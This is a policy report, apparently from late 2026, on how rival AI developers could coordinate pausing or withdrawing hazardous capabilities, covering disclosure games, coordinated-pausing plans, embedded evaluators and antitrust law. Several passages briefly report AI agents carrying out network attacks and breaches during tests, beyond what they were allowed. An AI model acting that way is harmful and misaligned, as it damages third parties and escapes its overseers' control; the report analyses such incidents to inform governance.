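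By then, much worse rumours were circulating. On 24 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, an encryption system used across the internet. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that he later stressed this was only a rumour. On 27 November he wrote that the laboratories would soon publish a theoretical advance that posed no imminent danger to systems in use. The speculation continued all weekend. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that some experts told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

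The two weeks of secrecy gave experts time to check the result. They did little to protect anyone from attack, because attackers could not have used the result and there was no patch to prepare. Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Claude had spent about a week on an earlier attack against a weakened version of another encryption standard, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. If Anthropic had published immediately and been wrong, that too would have been a false alarm.

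Once the rumours had spread, secrecy was doing more harm than good. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, couldn't see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper at that point. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. Anthropic could have named the systems that were not at risk without publishing the method. Aaronson's reassurance on 27 November had not stopped the rumours, but one from Anthropic might have been more convincing, because Anthropic had the results and Aaronson was passing on what others had told him.

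Companies would have done the most harm by abandoning the new encryption standards. Many still use older encryption, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so CIRG advised them to keep switching to the new standards. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast switch.

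Withdrawing a system early does much less harm when nobody depends on it yet. In July, the developers of HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, withdrew it from the US standards process one day after Anthropic published an improved attack on it, and no product in use had to change.

The panic was a false alarm, but the finding may still matter. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether it will ever be practical. Its members, who take part as individuals, review claimed breaks and advise on how to disclose them and warn the people affected. They also asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted attack, so others can judge what remains safe.

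### One voice too many, or none

Like Aaronson, Charles Hoskinson hinted at the secret. He had been briefed, and he posted a scrambled version of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Another user had AI models guess titles until one matched. Each person who gives a hint may think it harmless, but keeping a secret requires everyone who knows it to stay quiet.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The decision goes wrong even though everyone means well, because any member of the group can act alone and the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about acting.

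Suppose five AI developers know of a hazard that they should keep secret for now, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose it. The chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If disclosure required agreement from a majority of the five, the chance of a wrong disclosure would be under 1%. If all five instead relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one discloses would be closer to 10% than 41%.

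One firm can disclose a hazard alone, but a shared capability remains available until all five firms withdraw it. By the same arithmetic, if withdrawal is the right choice and each firm has an independent 10% chance of wrongly continuing to sell, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. A mistaken withdrawal by a single firm also tends to do less harm than a mistaken disclosure, because a published flaw can't be taken back, whereas the firm can restore its model and many of its customers can use a rival's in the meantime.

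The curse applies when firms are willing to speak. If disclosure is embarrassing or expensive, each firm may instead wait for another to do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985. Suppose every firm gains 100 if at least one discloses, and each firm that discloses gives up 20 of that. In the equilibrium where all the firms behave alike, each discloses with a probability that leaves every firm indifferent between disclosing and waiting. With two firms, each discloses 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4%. With five, each discloses 33% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 13%.

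Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that anyone about to act alone should treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. This advice is sensible if the others have seen the same evidence and decided to keep quiet. But if they haven't noticed the hazard, their silence is no evidence about whether disclosure is wise. And if they are all waiting for someone else to speak, following the advice would only prolong the silence. Google's long silence about its May breaches could have had any of these causes.

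## Which arrangements would shorten the delay?

An arrangement shortens a delay only if it removes the cause. Firms may withdraw a hazardous capability late because they detect the hazard late, gain privately from keeping the capability, learn slowly that others have withdrawn theirs, or lack common knowledge of the danger. A faster warning helps a firm that hasn't noticed what its model can do, but not one that has noticed and is making money from it.

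### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a detailed plan for rival developers to stop together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
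3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only after they reach certain safety thresholds.

The plan goes further than a pause in the sense used here. Developers also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, which is a partial withdrawal, and withhold research that would help others build the same capability.

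#### A model fails its test

Suppose developers A, B and C share an auditor, and a model fails if it completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least 5 of 10 attempts. A's new model succeeds in 6. A stops training the model, postpones its release, cuts it off from outside networks and restricts any similar model already on sale. The auditor tells B and C the same day, under a standard clause in its contracts.

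B's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so it passed. B must still stop if its model is "similar" to A's. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power, but leave open how to measure similarity. A firm with a profitable model could choose whichever of these makes its model look different. Comparing the models on the skill that caused the alarm would be harder to dispute. It would matter here because the example uses real scores from AISI's test, 6 out of 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5.

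After A adds safeguards, it takes the test again, but ten attempts are too few to give a reliable result. A model that would succeed 60% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of passing by luck with a score below 5. If A may take the test four times, the chance of at least one pass rises to 52%. With 100 attempts and a limit of 50, the same model would pass a single retest only about 2% of the time. The developers would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and retests before any model fails, while none of them knows whom the rule will hurt.

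Alaga and Schuett give two other ways for the news to reach B and C. A could email them, which is quick but leaves B unsure whether C has heard. A could publish the failure, which informs everyone but may alert attackers. The shared auditor avoids both problems if its contracts require it to give every client the same warning. It may also ease some of the antitrust concerns about rivals talking to each other.

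#### From goodwill to law

The plan has four versions. The last column of the table comes from applying the models in earlier sections and is not part of the plan.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Cause of delay it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Slow news, if developers publish failures |
| Agreement | A promise to pause under stated conditions | Missing common knowledge, since all have the same plan |
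| Shared auditor | An agreement to pause if any client's model fails | Late detection and slow news |
| Law | A duty to test and to pause | Private gain, if the penalty is larger |

Nothing enforces the voluntary version by default. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could protect whistleblowers or let an outside body read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. They also point out that companies that never joined might come under pressure once the public knew others had paused.

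A developer can prepare in advance so that it has less to lose by pausing, and so less reason to carry on. Alaga and Schuett cite advice to plan other uses for computers that a pause would leave idle, and to avoid promising release dates. A developer can take both steps without a rival's consent.

The plan's weakest point is the threshold at which a model fails, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. They want it high, because a pause is intrusive, but low enough to catch every dangerous model. When they wrote, they knew of no tests for the ability to exploit software flaws, apart from expert probing of GPT-4. Such tests now exist, so the first step has become easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like the second step in the summer of 2026, when they paused training after their own models carried out attacks. No published account describes either company taking the third.

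### Channels for warnings

A person who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models usually has to tell each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Eight of the 12 coordinate with other organisations in some way, but recipients don't pass reports on by default. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and most identify the model only by name, although developers said they also need the version and how the user accessed the model.

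FLARE-AI, an open-source form intended to fix this, produces one standardised report that the sender can send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing it. Sending one report to every affected firm could close the 64-day gap between the first and last firms to learn of the hazard in the earlier example, if the sender knew which firms to include. The report would do less to create common knowledge among the firms unless it also listed its recipients.

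Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and some security researchers tried the form on real flaws they had found earlier. This is evidence about whether people can use the form, but not about whether it leads developers to repair or withdraw anything sooner.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, offers a private channel between companies. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only information sharing, so a member that receives a warning may keep selling.

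I found no evidence in the events of July 2026 that this channel sped anything up. Anthropic credited OpenAI's public announcement, not a private warning, with prompting its search for breaches. OpenAI made that announcement the day after it identified its own agents, so a private warning could have saved a day at most. Google's case is stronger evidence, because Google belongs to the Forum and still took until 18 September to disclose. However, the Forum's exchanges are confidential, and a warning that prevented an incident would leave no public trace.

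Government channels are also rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both leading companies have had clauses about rivals in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's version of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk if a rival was already endangering the world.

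Developers with these clauses promise to loosen their safeguards if a rival is careless, but don't promise to match a rival's restraint. The clauses may deter a rival that would lose from a general loosening of safeguards. But if several developers have them, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

A promise to match a rival's restraint can also fail when the rival has made the same promise, because each firm waits for the other to stop first and neither ever stops. Suppose there are five firms. One will stop whatever happens, a second will stop once one other has, a third once two others have, and the last two only once all four others have. Three firms stop, and the last two wait for each other. If either of those two were willing to stop after three others had, all five would stop.

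In June 2026, Anthropic took a position like that of the last two. Its *When AI builds itself* described how AI was speeding up AI research. Scientific American reported that the company also said the world should have the option to slow or pause development, and that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part. The company mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would never stop.

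The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says that a pause suits a company with billions of dollars in revenue, because the money keeps coming in. An offer to withdraw a capability together would be harder to dismiss as self-serving, since the company making it would give up some of its sales.

#### All sign or nobody leaves

Firms can escape the deadlock with a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed. If one refuses, nobody has to withdraw, so signing first is safe. An enforceable contract works even when each firm would gain most by being the only one to stay. In the earlier game, a firm scored 4 if it stayed after its rival had left, 3 if both left and 1 if both stayed. Refusing to sign keeps the rival in the market, so a firm can no longer get 4 and must choose between 3 and 1.

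If a contract takes effect only when all five firms sign, any one of them can block it. Requiring only four signatures removes that veto, but each firm would then like to be the one that doesn't sign and gains the others' customers.

#### Pledging in rounds

*On the Equivalence of Synchronous Coordination Game and Asynchronous Coordination Design* (Pan, 2024) studies a procedure that doesn't need everyone to sign. In each of several rounds, any firm may pledge to withdraw. Every firm sees the pledges, and nobody can take one back. In the last round, the remaining firms decide whether to withdraw. Payoffs depend only on who has withdrawn at the end, so a firm that pledges first does not spend time out of the market alone.

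In this report's first game, firms A and B choose only once, and both staying is an equilibrium. Adding a second round removes that equilibrium. If A pledges in the first round, B scores 3 by withdrawing or 0 by staying, so B withdraws. A can count on this, so it would rather pledge than let both stay.

Three firms that each need both of the others to withdraw require three rounds of pledges. With only two rounds, if one firm pledged first, the other two would face the original game in the last round, and both might stay. By the same reasoning, five such firms need five rounds, which would take a working week at one round a day. Firms that depend on each other less need fewer rounds. If four small developers would each follow the market leader, and only the leader needs all the others, two rounds are enough because the leader can pledge first.

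Pan looks at the worst equilibrium, so the results don't rely on the firms being optimistic. Pan's main result is that a coordinator who puts the firms into groups and has them decide in turn can't guarantee a better outcome than one who lets every firm pledge in any of the same number of rounds. A regulator running the procedure therefore wouldn't have to choose who goes first. The best order is very hard to compute for large networks of players, but not for five firms.

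The procedure fails if a firm does better by staying after the others have pledged to withdraw. For example, if B scores 4 by staying after A has pledged, B stays and A gets 0. Pan's assumptions exclude this case because they require that a firm that prefers joint withdrawal to no withdrawal also prefers to join once the others have pledged. The pledges must also be irreversible. A contract with a large penalty might qualify, but Anthropic's measures would not, because Anthropic calls them experiments.

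### The proposals of late 2026

The proposals that companies and the White House made between September and November mostly concern training and testing. The last column is again an assessment using the four causes.

| Proposal | What it asks | Status | Cause of delay it could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check a company's practices and report incidents | Begun at Anthropic, and OpenAI has pledged to match it | Late detection, slow news |
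| 60- to 90-day interval | A much more capable model may not help build later frontier models during this time | Amodei's proposal to Congress | Late detection |
| 14-day rule | Anthropic keeps a new frontier model out of capability research for two weeks | Anthropic's own experiment | Late detection |
| Capability limits | Developers show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold | OpenAI's proposal | Missing common knowledge |
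| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary, signed on 29 September | Late detection |

#### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his September essay, Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

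Evaluators given access to a company could confirm that its own researchers have stopped using a dangerous model. METR's review of Anthropic gives some idea of what such access allows. WPXI reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed staff, at Anthropic's invitation, to estimate the company's pace.

thezvi writes that the promise has not fully survived contact with reality. The companies let evaluators in but withhold full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. For a joint withdrawal, it matters even more whom the evaluators may tell. If they report only to the company that hosts them, rivals learn nothing sooner. If the same organisation works inside several companies and may pass on the fact that one has stopped, it comes close to Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor. Faster news can still backfire between firms that barely trust each other, as Fudenberg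 and Koh's first model showed.

#### Time to look before building further

Amodei's proposed interval is meant to give people time to study a new model before it speeds up work on its successors. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt.

The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how much time that takes. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents within 9 days, but Anthropic needed about three months to find its earliest breach. Two weeks would have been enough for the first case, but 90 days might not have been enough for the second. Close study of a new model might go faster than these investigations, which dealt with failures during tests.

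A wait also puts a firm at a greater competitive disadvantage if no other firm observes it. A developer that trains four frontier models a year would keep its newest one out of capability research for 56 days a year under the 14-day rule. Under the longer interval, this rises to between 240 and 360 days if all four models are capable enough to trigger it. A law that imposes the same wait on all developers removes most of the disadvantage, which is the best argument for legislating the longer wait. Customers would keep their access to models under either version.

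#### A public measure of capability

UA.News reports that OpenAI suggests measuring capability for its proposed limits by *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and promises to publish its results regularly. If every developer did this, they would all see at the same time that one had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average surprise per token. Suppose two models have the same total surprise on a passage, 260 units. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its perplexity is *e*², or 7.4. If the other splits it into 100, its perplexity is *e*^2.6, or 13.5. A shared rule, such as dividing by the number of characters, would remove this difference. Even then, how well a model predicts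 text in general is only indirect evidence of a particular hazard. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in cyber skill, especially if one developer had trained its model not to help with attacks.

OpenAI's first test for moving up a level would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. This resembles the last step of Alaga and Schuett's plan, since both require developers to show something before they proceed.

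#### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and Trump described its approach as self-policing. The signatories promise to monitor their models during training and deployment and ensure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length.

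Better monitoring could shorten the time to detect a hazard, but none of the four layers of control requires a company to stop selling a model or warn the other signatories. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or single method of testing. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A warning at such a meeting would reach six companies at once, and each could see that the others had heard it. This minor provision may be the accord's most useful part for addressing the lack of common knowledge. The accord also says that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law.

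### Objections and replies

#### Who writes the rules?

Critics argue that large developers want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of this (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Albergotti considered Clark and Amodei sincere, but even a sincere proposal can favour the company that makes it.

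The economist Alex Tabarrok has a better reply. According to UA.News, he says that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is public. But some of the lobbying was private until October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

Dario Amodei has asked since June for an agency, patterned on aircraft inspection, that could block or pull dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, Freedom Bunker reports. He complains that Amodei has no plans for aligning the officials who could switch AI off, though he has plans for aligning AI itself.

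The June order against Anthropic supports Le Pogam's worry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the government cited undefined national security concerns during a running dispute with the company. When an agency pulls one firm's model, that firm loses customers to its rivals. A rule covering every model with the same tested skill would leave officials less room for favouritism and remove more of the danger.

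#### Rivals abroad and open models

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead, so American developers could not repeat it many times without losing the lead, unless China joined the arrangement.

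Amodei would protect America's lead with controls on chip exports. thezvi replies that the lead is larger than he says and that there are other ways to manage the risk. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. If China's government believes this, export controls make it harder to get Chinese firms to join a withdrawal.

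The two countries may find it easier to agree on a narrow capability than on the overall pace of AI, since cyberattacks threaten both. Amodei welcomed the two governments' plan for a hotline to report AI incidents. The hotline could carry a warning from one government to the other, but each would still have to pass it on to its developers.

Open models limit every arrangement because an outsider can still publish a model equivalent to the one withdrawn. Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models, but this rule binds only those who join.

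#### Stops that nobody can see

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's six-week delay, because they never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, since Anthropic alone decides which work it exempts as safety research.

Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. A listed company could deliberately give rivals similar, if partial, assurance by reporting a withdrawal in a securities filing. Rivals would then have a dated statement backed by penalties for lying, and the company would not have to let them into its data centres.

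### Two remedies the models suggest

According to the models in earlier sections, fixed end dates and protection for the first firm to disclose would shorten the delay. Neither played a part in the 2026 AI cases described above, so the argument for using them in AI is theoretical.

#### A fixed end date

In the earlier example, seven firms never left, although each was losing 100 a day to gain 15, because none expected to be the last. Now suppose each firm knows that the other six will leave on 1 March. A firm that stayed until 2 March would certainly be the last and would lose 100 to gain 15, so each firm leaves on time.

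A common date is likely to fail if the firms expect one of them to ignore it, because the others can then no longer end the hazard by leaving, and each would rather stay and gain 15 a day. A penalty of more than 15 a day would make leaving worthwhile whatever the others did. If an inspector has only a one-in-ten chance of catching a firm that stays, the penalty must exceed 150. Browser makers managed a common date without penalties, but they had little to gain by staying.

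#### Protection for the first to disclose

In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, disclosing cost a firm 20, and there was a 13% chance that none of the five firms would disclose. If protection reduced the cost to 5, that chance would fall to about 2%.

Competition authorities often waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess, which gives each member a reason to hurry. Similar protection could reward AI developers for reporting a hazardous capability first, whereas car makers benefit from letting someone else announce a recall first. But it could also lead developers to publish before anyone has a fix. The protection should therefore cover a confidential report to a coordinator, who can check the finding and decide when to tell the public.

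Protecting the first firm to report from regulatory fines, but not from its victims' claims, would keep it liable for the harm it causes, as Amodei and thezvi both want. A firm that could escape those claims by reporting first would have less reason to prevent the harm. Firms might still keep quiet about a hazard for months and report it only when a rival seemed about to, so the protection would have to expire some days after a firm first learned of the hazard. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records could establish that date far better than outsiders.

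## What does the law allow and require?

Most of the arrangements just described require rivals to discuss when each will stop selling something. Antitrust law, known outside the United States as competition law, restricts such discussions. A government order would avoid the problem, but few authorities clearly have the power to issue one.

### May competitors agree to stop selling?

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two firms that each decide alone to withdraw a product don't break this law, even if each is watching the other.

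Courts condemn the most harmful kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without asking about their effects or motives. These agreements are illegal *per se*. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

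Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output and condemn it per se. A joint withdrawal seems at least as vulnerable to such a ruling, because customers lose something they already use. But in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit on televised college football, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers can't easily make that argument, since each can sell its model without the others' consent.

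Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thinks this ruling may stop courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition, for example because a joint test lets customers compare the safety of models, which they can't judge for themselves.

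Antitrust enforcers have reason to be suspicious of cooperation that sounds responsible. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on smog to avoid competing over pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the allegation.

### How the design changes the answer

Suppose firms A and B both sell a model that can break into company networks.

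A and B run the greatest legal risk if they simply agree to switch off the capability on 1 March. The contract that takes effect only when every firm has signed carries the same risk, however useful it would be against strategic delay. A and B could reduce the harm to competition by withdrawing only the hazardous capability and continuing to compete on everything else, but a court might still call that a limit on output.

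A and B could instead agree on a common safety test and let each firm decide alone how to respond to its own result, which looks more like ordinary standard-setting. According to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing and the sharing of threat information lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also argues that rival laboratories can work together for consumers' benefit if they follow proper antitrust procedures. If A and B add a promise to withdraw any model that fails the test, their arrangement closely resembles the bare agreement again.

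Under Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor plan, A and B would sign separate contracts with the auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement between the firms, but if one firm fails a test, another firm's product still comes off the market. A court could therefore conclude that the firms had agreed with each other through the auditor.

A binding government order removes most of the antitrust risk of acting together, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. A request from officials gives much less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval did not excuse price-fixing by oil companies, and the White House accord of September 2026 gives its signatories no immunity. But firms may lobby together for a law that would bind them all.

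Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, checks and penalties that make a joint withdrawal work also prove that an agreement exists. The loosest designs are therefore the safest legally, but they do the least to assure each firm that the other will withdraw.

### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer to slow down together and the other executives' public support as acceptance. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they don't object to any company slowing down alone.

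The case has at least two weak points. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour by rivals, and four executives endorsing a general direction may not be enough. The subscribers would also have to show that the pact harmed them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent suit against Google that failed on this point because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. AI subscribers could have the same difficulty, since new models kept appearing after September.

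The suit was still pending in November, when the judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling doesn't settle whether there was an agreement.

Plaintiffs who win such a case receive three times their loss. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and an unlawful two-month withdrawal reduces the value of their subscriptions by 5%. Together they lose $20 million, so the firms owe $60 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it would also face years of litigation and have to hand over internal documents about its rivals.

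### Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition by their purpose or effect. Its examples include limits on production and technical development, so it covers a pact to hold back AI. It can apply even without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports, in a discussion of pricing algorithms, that EU officials can rely on evidence of coordinated behaviour or exchanges of information.

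Unlike American law, Article 101 has a written exception. An agreement is lawful if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Firms judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions and risk a fine if they are wrong.

Two European cases illustrate what competitors may and may not agree to do. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient machines together. This joint withdrawal survived because the Commission could calculate the environmental benefit to society, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law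 required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

AI developers who withdrew a cyber capability would want their case to resemble the washing-machine case, so they would need evidence that withdrawing together prevented attacks and that neither firm could have achieved this alone. That evidence would include the share of attackers who would move to a remaining firm, *m* in the first section's example. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors discuss environmental standards but not AI withdrawals.

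### Guidance and exemptions

American companies have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors than they had two years ago. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on the subject, issued in 2000. According to the American Action Forum, the agencies considered them outdated and unsuited to technologies such as AI. The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and extended the deadline for public comment to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

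Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was deeply suspicious of such requests and compared them to digging a moat against competitors. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors also opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance, or quick answers for companies that ask about a specific plan.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* stresses that guidance and exemptions protect firms to different degrees. Guidance describes what the federal agencies intend to do. It may persuade a judge, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have blocked the subscribers' suit. Only Congress can create a new exemption.

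The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats and defences without breaking antitrust law. It would probably let one developer tell another about a jailbreak that attackers use to break into networks, but it wouldn't let them agree to stop selling a hazardous capability. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the act runs only until 11 December 2026 and that the House of Representatives has voted to extend it to 2035.

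A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill. Sharing this information would help rivals learn of a hazard sooner, but the bill as described covers only information sharing.

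The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge registered joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial. The Defense Production Act may reach further, because it allows the government to sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Whether it could cover the withdrawal of a cyber model is untested.

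### Has legal risk delayed anyone?

Legal risk could delay a coordinated withdrawal even if a court would eventually approve it. Before one developer's safety staff call another's, the two firms' lawyers may want to agree on who attends, what they may discuss and who keeps notes. The lawyers may also advise against setting a common exit date. Each firm would then have to watch for the other to move, which would make the joint exit much slower.

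A company can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised answers on urgent health matters within seven days of receiving all the information. In an earlier example, withdrawing first was worthwhile only if a rival followed within 10 days. Even a seven-day review would take most of that time.

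There is some evidence that legal doubt limits what rivals tell each other. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models but weren't sure how much they could lawfully share. The companies said clearer rules would allow more cooperation. That month, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said the division was monitoring collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

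The evidence from September suggests the opposite. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't need a waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Two days later Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, said he would hold a meeting with any leading laboratory that had a concern, but that none had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

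There is no published case of a firm postponing a withdrawal or pause because its lawyers objected, and no evidence that firms spaced out their announcements to avoid looking coordinated. Anthropic and OpenAI published their November proposals within hours of each other while the lawsuit was pending. But companies would rarely publish such legal advice, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that it has no effect. The companies also have a motive to exaggerate how much antitrust law hinders them, because an exemption would be valuable to them and the law gives them a respectable excuse for doing nothing.

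### Who can order a withdrawal?

The EU has the clearest powers. Its AI Act defines *withdrawal* as any measure meant to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A *recall* is any measure meant to get a system back from its deployers, the organisations already using it, or to switch it off for them. This report has so far used "withdrawal" to mean ending existing customers' access, which is closer to a recall in EU law. Neither definition clearly covers a model that only the developer's own staff use.

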